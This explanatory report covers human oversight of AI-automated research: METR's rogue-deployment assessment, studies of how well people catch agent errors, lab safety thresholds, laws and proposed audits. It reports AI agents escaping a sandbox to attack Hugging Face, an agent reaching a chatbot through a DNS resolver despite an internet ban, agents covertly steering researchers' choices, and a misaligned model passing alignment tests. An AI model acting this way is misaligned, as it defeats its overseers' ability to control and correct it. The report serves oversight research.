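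Agents' opportunity to misbehave depended on the companies' checks. The most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so reading their reasoning was likely to work as a way to monitor them. Monitors miss things and testers have evaded them, but METR thought the models of the time would have great difficulty doing so.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become considerably harder to stop within months.

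The conclusion depends on the difference between routine monitoring and an investigation. Routine monitoring covers a sample of records and flags a few cases, so it can miss something small for a long time, as it did with the January incident at Anthropic. People can search every record once they know what they are looking for, as Anthropic did with its 481 million transcripts, but something has to prompt them to start.

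METR had more independence than in its earlier work because the companies had no right to approve the public report. They could still remove private information about themselves, and any of them could have left the project without METR announcing it. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to its conclusions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. The assessment describes the models and safeguards of February and March 2026. Since then, the labs have given agents more of the work and extended their monitoring. METR tentatively plans to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

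## How well people catch errors in automated work

A person who opens an agent's transcript may still miss errors in it. For example, an engineer whose agent deleted a slow step has to notice the deletion, remember what the step did and realise that test scores will now be too high. Safety reviewers read few transcripts, so engineers like this one have to catch most errors, though they are busy and mostly see work that is fine.

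### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can make the supervisor's job harder as it takes over more of the work. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where computers already did much of the routine control.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, including taking over when the system fails. Failures tend to happen in unusual conditions, so taking over is often harder than the routine work was. People need practice to do it well, but the computer now does the routine work that used to give them practice.

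Watching for failures is also hard. Bainbridge drew on experiments in which even motivated people could not pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happened. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator may be able to judge only whether a particular decision looks acceptable, not whether it is right.

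Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She also noted that supervisors who had once done the work by hand relied on skills that later supervisors would lack.

Suppose an engineer reviews 20 pieces of agent work a day, and one in 200 contains a serious mistake. She will see one about every two weeks. If the agent becomes ten times as reliable, she will see one about every 20 weeks, and by then she will probably be reading less carefully. The company may still be better off. If she used to catch half the mistakes, one got through every four weeks, whereas now one gets through every 20 weeks even if she catches none. Bainbridge's argument matters most for rare mistakes that do great damage, where the company was counting on a person to step in.

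The engineer also has more time than a plant operator, who may have only minutes to act. She can usually spend an hour on a piece of code, run it again or ask a colleague.

### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the software did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over an urgent X-ray that the hospital's model put at the back of the queue. In a commission error, the radiologist follows the software's advice even though the X-ray contradicts it.

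The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks possible cancers. The six most skilled readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they used the software. Six readers are too few to say much about experts in general, but the result suggests that an aid can make even skilled reviewers perform worse.

People also check less after a run of good results. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One checked the system's work at first, then decided it was doing well and stopped. Another started checking again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Checking less can be sensible, especially when little is at stake, but it becomes a problem when people carry the habit over to work that the AI does less reliably.

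### Hidden defects in an agent's code

Dissanayake and colleagues then tested how well people check an agent's code. Their 36 participants, most of them intermediate Python programmers, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied tests fail in two, and had a defect that the tests did not detect in two. The researchers had told all participants that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

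In one task, the agent's code had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the study has results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

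In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the required tests, but many of these checks were too general to help, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In five cases, a participant produced output that exposed the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

The tasks came in two rounds, and participants saw how their first three solutions had done before they started the second.

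| Share of hidden-defect tasks in which the participant... | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Did any extra check | 92% | 91% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed it | 28% | 51% |

People did extra checks about as often in the second round, but they recognised and fixed many more defects. The feedback probably helped, though the study had no comparison group without it, and participants had also had more practice. One participant said that failing a task he thought he had passed made him suspect "a trap".

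A visible failure may have had a similar but brief effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people faced the second situation, so this result is tentative.

More skilled programmers also fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

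The 39% average can't be used as an estimate of how many errors engineers at the labs catch. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different set of defects would have given a different average. Lab engineers might catch more errors, since they are more skilled than most of the participants, and some participants said the tasks felt unimportant. But a third of the tasks contained a hidden defect and participants wore eye-tracking glasses, so they were probably more alert than an engineer who has already approved many routine changes.

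The mismatch between confidence and accuracy is more likely to carry over. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kaufman and colleagues, which also found that programmers judged AI-written checks on code poorly and overconfidently. Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more useful. On average, the 16 participants who caught one hidden defect but missed the other rated their checking almost a point more thorough for the one they caught.

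### Learning with and without AI

Programming skill helped people find defects, so it matters whether people who work with AI still acquire it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The developers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a random half could use a chat assistant that could write the full solution to both. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

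The quiz tested debugging, code reading and understanding of the ideas behind the library, all of which people need to check AI-written code. According to InfoQ (2026), the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about one experiment in 100. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

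The gap was largest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. Bainbridge made the same point about practice, but the people in this study were still learning.

Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. The 12 who relied on it to write or fix their code averaged about 33%. Another 12, who asked it about concepts or had it explain the code it wrote, averaged about 70%, roughly the same as the group without AI. But people chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway.

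Other trials have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a 211-person trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI. Most of the gain remained a week later, mainly among people who had used the assistant for explanations. In another set of trials, totaling 1,222 participants, people did better while they had AI help and worse once it was gone, especially if they had asked for solutions instead of hints.

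These experiments lasted hours or days and mostly tested people who were learning something new. They are reasonable evidence that people who hand over a task learn less from it, but they provide little evidence about how fast an engineer with ten years' experience loses a skill she has stopped using.

### Choosing between an agent's options

People who direct research also make decisions based on what agents tell them. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial of how agents influence experts' research decisions, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026). The researchers secretly assigned each agent an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time.

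How many decisions the agents changed depends on what people would have chosen otherwise. If the two options were equally attractive, people would have picked the favoured one half the time anyway, so the agents would have changed about 36 decisions in every 100. If people already leaned towards the favoured options, the agents changed fewer.

People may not notice what influences their judgment. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers altered the asking prices on property listings. The price swayed experienced estate agents as much as it swayed students, but the students admitted it and most of the agents denied it.

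*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes the right to make decisions from effective control over them. A manager who knows much less than her subordinate will often approve what he proposes, so he has the real authority even though she could overrule him. An agent that has run 50 experiments has a similar advantage over a person who has read its summary.

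### Testimony from the labs

Some staff at the labs describe losing touch with the work, much as Bainbridge predicted. Daniel Selsam, the OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code anymore, also wrote that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models. In his view, researchers increasingly depend on the models even to see what is going on. His colleague roon wrote that there was no real choice but to have another copy of the model read the first one's output.

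One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. They wrote that they sometimes had no idea what they had been doing, and that they did not understand why things broke.

These statements come from individuals who may not be typical. Anthropic chose which employees to quote, although it had little reason to pick remarks that make its oversight look weak. The statements are good evidence that some staff feel they understand less than they used to, but they don't show how many errors staff miss.

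Anthropic also reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year, even on the hardest tasks. The company treats this as a sign that Claude's code is getting better. It probably is, but as with OpenAI's counts of interventions, the decline may also reflect people reading less closely.

### Green's objection to human oversight rules

A rule that requires human review can do harm if reviewers miss many errors. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they assume people can do the required checking, while the evidence suggests that people often can't. The policies then create a false sense of security. They make it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm, and they let the agency and the vendor blame the reviewer when something goes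 wrong.

A reviewer who catches 39% of defects is better than none, but harm comes when a company relies on her to catch more than she does. Suppose 10% of an agent's changes are defective and the company assumes that reviewers will catch 90% of those. It expects 1% of all changes to be defective after review. If the reviewers actually catch 39%, then 6.1% of all changes will still be defective. Had the company known that, it might have given the agent less work.

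Green proposes requiring institutions to justify using an algorithm at all, and to present evidence that the planned oversight works before they rely on it.

### Conditions that improve review

Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996) in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Naming someone as responsible may not make them feel accountable. An engineer who approves 50 changes a day is formally accountable for each one but may not expect anyone to ask her about any of them.

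Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors would pick a piece of research, give the team short notice and question its members for up to about 90 minutes. The team could use AI to find and display its work but not to answer questions. For each important part, at least one person would have to explain what it does and why the team built it that way. If nobody could, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team had fixed the problem.

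Auditing a small random sample of projects would be enough to detect a widespread loss of understanding, just as sampling transcripts works well for detecting habits. If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits, so the method would work poorly for finding a single badly understood change. A team could also understand its design well enough to pass and still have missed a defect in the code. No lab has tried the method yet.

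AI can help reviewers too. Anthropic's automated reviewer found bugs that good engineers had missed. Bodkin and colleagues cite Saunders and colleagues (2022) on language models that write critiques to help people judge a text. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had the agent write tests for its own code and then ran them. The researchers write that the value of such tests depends on whether the person understands what they cover, notices what they leave out and can interpret the results.

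### Planted errors

A company's record of approvals can't show whether any of these measures work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, notes that careful approval and rubber-stamping look the same in such a record. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 changes, of which 50 are faulty, and each rejects 50. If one rejects exactly the faulty changes and the other rejects changes at random, both have an approval rate of 95%, but the second catches only two or three of the faulty ones.

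A company could tell these reviewers apart by planting errors for them to find. Pistillo and colleagues give two precedents from the United States. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds and records how often the screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories face sanctions unless they process samples whose correct results they have not been told alongside samples from real patients.

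At an AI company, the planted error could be a code change with a hidden security hole. Pistillo and colleagues suggest spreading such flaws across all agent activity and measuring the share that gets past both the monitors and the people. Suppose a company plants 200 flaws and its monitors flag 150 of them. Reviewers recognise 60 of the flagged flaws, and engineers notice 20 of the 50 that the monitors missed. The other 120 get through, so the miss rate is 60%. The company would also learn that its reviewers dismissed 90 flaws the monitors had flagged.

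Apollo Research has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors by planting failures in real agent transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo wrote in November 2026 that nobody had run or published a comparable test of the labs' human reviewers. Anthropic acknowledges in its August risk report that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step. OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

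Reviewers who suspect that a company has planted errors to test them are likely to be more careful than usual, which makes the test results look too good. The planted errors also need to be about as hard to spot as real ones, and the company must remove any that reviewers miss before they affect a model.

If five of the 50 or so transcripts that Anthropic's safety reviewers read each week were planted to test for one kind of error, they would make up only about a tenth of the reading. After a year the company would have about 250 results, enough to estimate its reviewers' miss rate on that kind of error to within about six percentage points.

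## Decisions reserved for people in company policies and law

Reviewers who find a serious problem need the authority to stop the work, and someone has to decide in advance which events should stop it. Since 2011, people have kept the decision to release a model or scale it up. AI companies and some governments have written rules that affect this decision when AI does much of the research.

In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries proposed that AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly agree and help. The proposal also covers an AI that builds new systems as capable as itself. It came from a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a conference series on extreme risks from AI.

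The statement doesn't specify how much a single approval can cover. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, researchers approved the run, and their agent then rewrote its own code for 80 rounds without anyone approving the individual changes. This followed the rule if approving the whole run is enough, but not if a person must approve every improvement. Bodkin and colleagues also argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless.

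### Thresholds in company policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that links safeguards to what their models can do. All three policies include thresholds for automated AI research.

| Policy | Trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
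| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), High level | A model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024 | Company leaders, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group; a board committee can overrule them |
| The same framework, Critical level | A superhuman AI research scientist exists, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | As above |
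| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), acceleration level | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council |
| The same framework, automation level | A model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | As above |

Cotra explains that Anthropic's threshold has two parts. The company must observe or expect the doubling, and the cause must plausibly be AI automating research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

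The policies also differ in what they require once a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI must halt further development at its Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's research thresholds, the company reviews the safety case before using the model internally on a large scale. Anthropic once promised to stop training whenever its safeguards fell short, but it dropped that promise in February 2026 and now relies more on regular public risk reports.

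Some of these triggers depend on the speed of progress, which a company can measure only after the fact. OpenAI's Critical level would apply if improvements that took 20 weeks in 2024 took four weeks, and this pace lasted several months. By then, OpenAI would have made several such improvements. It can act sooner by judging whether it has built a superhuman research scientist, but that judgement is much less precise.

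OpenAI may be close to reaching its High level. The automated research intern it announced in September 2026 seems to help researchers much as a good research engineer would, although it still needs frequent steering.

### OpenAI's training pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's leaders had to decide whether to stop some training. On 20 July, the company discovered that agents it was testing had compromised its research infrastructure and were attacking Hugging Face. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that thousands of agents had escaped their sandbox and hundreds had joined the attack. The attack surprised OpenAI's officials, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).

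OpenAI shut down the service that ran agents' code during training and restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes a pause in "frontier training efforts", but much other research continued. Some projects resumed under the new controls while others waited for further changes. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing that OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on Astra, its most capable new model, went to testing the security improvements.

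On 7 August, when OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattack skills, a separate restriction limited staff to running it in more secure research environments. Over the next week, the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

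These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing in question, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction greatly reduced work on the model that worried OpenAI, as the company wanted, but it hardly reduced total training. OpenAI concluded that computing power will naturally move to other uses when new controls restrict one of them. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* calls this chart the most useful part of OpenAI's account.

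OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the rules that followed. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained smaller models and collected more evidence that they behaved as intended. It also extended its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models do.

Under OpenAI's new system, the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams at once. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Work therefore stops by default when people are unsure, whereas it usually continues when an engineer clicks through approval requests. OpenAI aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting a concern, so an agent could keep working for up to an hour after detection if both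 steps take the full 30 minutes.

The new controls failed within five weeks. On 20 September, an agent that was not allowed to use the internet during an information-search test found that it could reach a DNS resolver, which looks up the numerical address for a website's name. It used the resolver to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training for a second time and stopped running its most capable models altogether. It said it would restart only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked the system again to look for others.

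The two pauses are good evidence that people at OpenAI were able and willing to stop expensive work. They also show how much the decision to stop depends on timely information. OpenAI paused training only after the damage at Hugging Face, because the monitors that would have given earlier warning were not running. It did not attribute either pause to its threshold for AI self-improvement, and in both cases it decided for itself what it would need to see before restarting.

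### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

The question at Anthropic was whether a number had passed two. No incident forced a decision, so the answer depended on how the company and its reviewers interpreted the evidence.

METR had already disagreed with Anthropic about this kind of evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. This criticism of the argument does not mean that the risk was high. METR explained in May that it had since published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines it described.

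In August, Anthropic stated that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. METR reviewed that statement in November and estimated that the speed-up was about twofold. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed what METR called the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra went further than METR, arguing that Anthropic had already met it, based on her reading of the policy and METR's findings.

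People could reach these different conclusions without anyone misreporting the facts, because METR's estimate was uncertain enough for the true figure to be on either side of the threshold. The second part of the test is even harder for outsiders to check, because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for thinking AI was the main cause of the continuing acceleration. METR could publish its disagreement but had no authority to decide the matter.

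A more exact threshold might not solve this problem. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger, in which 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. One respondent warned that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger that worries people. For example, if a company limited the share of code that AI writes, staff would know when they had crossed the limit but would learn little about whether they still controlled the research.

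### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly written rules for AI products, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of a company's internal testing. Bodkin and colleagues point out that rules that apply only from public release do not address the risks of automated research, because companies use their strongest models internally first.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. Developers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do, override their output and stop them. Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act does not clearly specify how much these people must understand.

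High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education and some medical devices, so the article could cover the hospital's X-ray model. The article does not cover an agent merely because the agent does AI research. The Act also exempts research, testing and development on AI systems before they go on the market. The duties for high-risk systems have been postponed until December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

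The EU AI Act requires companies that sell the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks from developing them as well as from their use. Many companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Under the code, a company should continue developing a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, and it should count a model's ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk. But the company makes that judgement itself, and a model kept purely for internal research could fall outside the rules.

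California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers companies' internal use of their own models. It requires companies with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how they review risks before deciding to use a model extensively inside the company.

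Companies must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. SB 53 defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Many faults in automated research would not meet this definition. For example, an agent that deleted a data-cleaning step would make test scores unreliable without putting anyone in immediate danger.

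New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it largely follows California's law, but companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers to put advanced systems through a government evaluation programme before deploying them. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

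| Law or bill | Covers research inside a company? | Must a person approve research by AI? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No, unless the system is itself high-risk | No |
| EU rules and code for general-purpose models | Partly, for models the company puts on the EU market | No, but signatories should stop if they judge the risk unacceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for catastrophic risks from internal use | No |
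| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, on similar terms | No |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Mainly concerns systems before deployment | No |

None of these measures would turn the 2024 Beijing statement into law. SB 53 comes closest to covering automated research, but a company could comply by publishing a framework that lets AI agents approve one another's experiments, as long as the company explained how it managed the catastrophic risks.

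### Measuring the oversight gap

Three recent proposals would give companies or regulators better information about who controls automated research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, several of which concern the oversight gap. It defines oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. It treats an organisation's capacity for oversight separately, because a company may have enough experts and monitoring tools but decide not to spend time or money using them.

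Suppose a team makes 20 changes a week, each needing an hour of review, but people spend only 15 hours reviewing, which leaves a gap of 5 hours. Agents then raise the number of changes to 100 a week. The agents make fewer mistakes, so each change needs only half an hour of review, and the researchers use the time they save on coding to double their reviewing to 30 hours. The changes now need 50 hours of review, so the gap grows to 20 hours, even though the code is better and people spend more time reviewing it.

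The gap would shrink with other numbers. Chan and colleagues note that agents leave far more detailed records than people do, and that companies can monitor them continuously, which would be impractical and unacceptable with human staff. But they also expect faster progress to make each decision more consequential, because the next model to be approved could be a much larger jump in capability.

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies start with the measures that are easiest to collect, such as how researchers spend their time, how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions and what permissions agents have. Governments could collect some of the more sensitive figures confidentially. They also advise interpreting the metrics together. For example, a company would have good reason to worry if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while its work contained more defects.

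The most direct metric of whether oversight works is also the hardest to collect. Companies would have to look back at defects, work out who or what had reviewed each one, and record how long it took to find. They would learn of an oversight failure only after it happened, and would miss any defects that nobody found. Bodkin and colleagues also object that Chan and colleagues do not say what value of any metric should make a company stop.

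### Apollo's reporting standard

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research want companies to report such information in a common form. Companies now disclose it voluntarily, at irregular intervals and with their own definitions. Under the proposal, the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence would set up a task force to quickly write a minimum standard. Companies would then report either directly to the government or through the safety reports that state or federal laws require, or both.

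The standard would focus on the review of agents' work and decisions about the research, both of which Pistillo and colleagues think companies are starting to hand over. They expect companies to face more pressure to hand over decisions as agents do everything else faster. If a project takes nine days of work and one day of waiting for approval, approval takes up a tenth of the time. Once agents can do the work in one day, approval takes up half the time, and a company that removes it can finish twice as fast.

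In their summary, they write that companies are increasingly handing off high-level decisions such as safety assessments and deployment. Their evidence for this is weak. They cite Anthropic's report that Claude leads 26% of its research and development, but a person still supervises the tasks Claude leads and approves the results. The evidence better fits what they write later in their report, that decision-making is the part companies have handed over least. There they write that consequential go/no-go decisions remain under human control, with senior people such as chief executives, chief scientists and Responsible Scaling Officers.

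Pistillo and colleagues also cite Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, in which agents chose their own experiments but people still chose the problem. Their account of what could go wrong later is more convincing. An agent with power over research plans could favour model designs that are harder to monitor, or approve safety experiments that waste computing time. Reviewers would find it harder to recognise such choices as harmful than to spot a bad line of code.

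A reporting standard would let governments compare companies and notice changes early. It would not by itself limit what a company could hand over to AI systems, and officials would need a way to check the reports. A company could truthfully report that a person signed every go/no-go decision even if that person had read only an agent's summary. Planting errors, as Apollo suggests, would help expose this because it measures what people catch.

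### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues would allow research to continue only if the team behind it understands the work, which they would test through comprehension audits. They found no published policy for frontier AI with this condition, since existing policies rely on criteria such as dangerous capabilities or evidence that a model is misaligned.

The team must thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves, and why they made their main decisions. They must also know the results well, but they don't have to explain what happens inside the model beyond what the field generally knows. The auditors test what the team understood when they approved the work, so anything they learned later does not count.

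Auditors can give a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure. A failure pauses releases, including internal ones. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company could be forced to withdraw earlier releases. Teams could appeal, but the restrictions would normally stay in place in the meantime.

The number of audits needed depends on how common failures are. If a share f of all projects would fail, the chance that n audits find at least one failure is

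1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 25% of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁷) of finding at least one failure. At up to 90 minutes each, the meetings would take up to about 26 hours a quarter, and the auditors would need much longer to prepare. If only 10% of projects would fail, it would take 44 audits to have the same chance of finding one.

Seventeen audits can miss less common failures. When 10% of projects would fail, there is a 17% chance that the audits find nothing, and when 5% would fail, the chance is 42%. The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only half, they would need 35 audits instead of 17 to have a 99% chance of catching a problem that affects a quarter of the work. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose some projects at random and others because of warning signs, such as large changes with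 few review comments.

Good auditors may be hard to find because they need to know as much as the company's own experts, learn its private methods and stay for months, yet remain independent enough to stop a release. Bodkin and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving embedded outside auditors meaningful access, which would make such audits possible, but neither has agreed to let the auditors halt work.

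Passing an audit requires only that someone on the team understands each important part. The executive who approves the release does not have to participate.

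## Whether the AutoML record is a guide to automated AI research

Since 2011, people have looked at a shrinking share of what their AutoML software tries, and for most of that time this did little harm. One view is that people will keep moving up to higher-level decisions in AI research, as they did with AutoML. The opposing view is that AutoML was safe to leave unsupervised for reasons that no longer hold. There is also a proposal to have AI systems do the checking that people can't.

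### People moving up to higher-level decisions

In each period, software took over more of the work of proposing and testing designs, while people mostly still set the goal and decided whether to use the result. The hospital researcher could safely ignore most of her candidate models because they were never used to label patients' X-rays.

Recent data fit the same pattern. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well. OpenAI says that its staff still set research priorities and that the automated researcher it hopes to build would work under human supervision.

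Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict something similar for work in general. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect people and organisations to keep control of advanced AI, and controlling it to become a growing part of people's jobs.

People can sometimes leave an enormous amount of AI work unread without harm. Pistillo and colleagues describe how OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents generated 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. People could trust the result without reading all of this because a computer had verified it.

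The evidence for the pattern has gaps, however. Anthropic studied interactive sessions, which involve a person by design, so its results provide little evidence about agents that other agents start. The person making the decisions may also not understand what the agent did.

The history of computer chess, which Khuat and colleagues use as an analogy for AutoML, also suggests that the pattern can end. When Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, it used a library of openings that people had supplied, and grandmasters adjusted the program between games. Twenty years later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself with almost no human input, and strong players began to learn from chess programs instead of teaching them. Khuat and colleagues doubted that people would ever give up oversight, but they expected software to eventually need less human help, even with formulating problems.

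People also need a way to learn the higher-level job. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that junior employees fell from 21% of Anthropic's technical staff in early 2025 to 14%, and their share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Managers now put more weight on judgement and independence. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that if the whole industry stops hiring junior engineers, it will eventually have no senior ones. Anthropic can hire experienced people from elsewhere for now, so a shortage would take years to appear.

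### Why AutoML was safe to leave alone

AutoML needed little supervision because people had defined the search space, an easily computed score determined which design was best, and the program could not alter the test that produced the score. All three conditions were already weakening before language-model agents arrived.

In architecture search, the search space itself excluded bad designs. The searches behind AutoML-Zero and Lion were much less restricted, and people compensated by analyzing the parts of each winning program.

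They could do so because each search produced only one program that anyone meant to use. Agents at an AI company produce thousands of code changes that go into use, so the unread work now includes accepted work as well as failed attempts. This is probably the most important difference from the hospital researcher's search. Companies can still restrict agents, for example by letting them edit only one file, as autoresearch does. But an agent restricted that way can't do most of the work that the labs now delegate.

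In *Crisp and Fuzzy Tasks* (2024), the AI safety researcher Jan Leike distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) adopts his distinction. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, for example about what a research paper implies.

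Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they can't write down a rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute focus on fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. An agent trained on human approval of such work learns to produce whatever people approve of, including the mistakes they tend to miss.

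Much of the work of making models more capable has clear measures of success. AlphaEvolve's faster matrix multiplication is one example. The AutoML record should be a fairly good guide to such work.

The AutoML record is a worse guide to alignment research. Developers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause serious harm to see whether it would, so they use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how well the results apply to the model the developers want to use. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from "Hacker-Opus", a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

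A score can mislead even without cheating. In the weak-to-strong project, a method that scored well on small models brought no clear improvement in production training. The results of the August 2026 study held up better, but *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a paper on that study, cautions that they may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

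AutoML also included work that couldn't be judged by score alone. Explaining why architecture search scored well was a fuzzy task, and researchers often got it wrong until they compared its designs with random ones. The mistake wasted some computing and was easy to correct.

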